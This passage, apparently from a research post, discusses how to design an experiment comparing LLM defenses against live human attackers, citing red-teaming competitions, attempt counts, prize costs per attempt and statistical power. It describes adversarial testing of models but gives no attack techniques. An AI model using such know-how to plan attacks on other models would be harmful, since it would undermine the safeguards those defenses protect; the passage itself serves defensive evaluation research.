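### What a live human column would take

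None of these four studies trained copies of one model against different attackers and then tested each copy against live people. Li, Han and colleagues excluded defenders trained against particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared defenses that work in quite different ways, and the two competitions compared finished models that differ in size, data and almost everything else. The matrix from the late 2025 competition comes closest, but it replayed stored attacks, and its models weren't copies of one model trained against different attackers.

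Such an experiment wouldn't need a huge number of attempts. Suppose people succeed in 1% of attempts against one defender and 2% against another. If attempts were independent, about 1,200 against each defender would make that difference twice its standard error. The late 2025 competition collected an average of about 21,000 attempts per model. Its prizes came to roughly 15 cents per attempt, and the spring competition's to about 10 cents, not counting the cost of running the competitions.

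Finding enough skilled people is harder. Attempts aren't independent when 50 entrants make most of them, and one person with a good template can change a whole row of results. If many people each attacked every defender, experimenters could compare the defenders person by person. They would also need to include the starting model, which the study of ordinary users tested but the human tests of Meta SecAlign left out.
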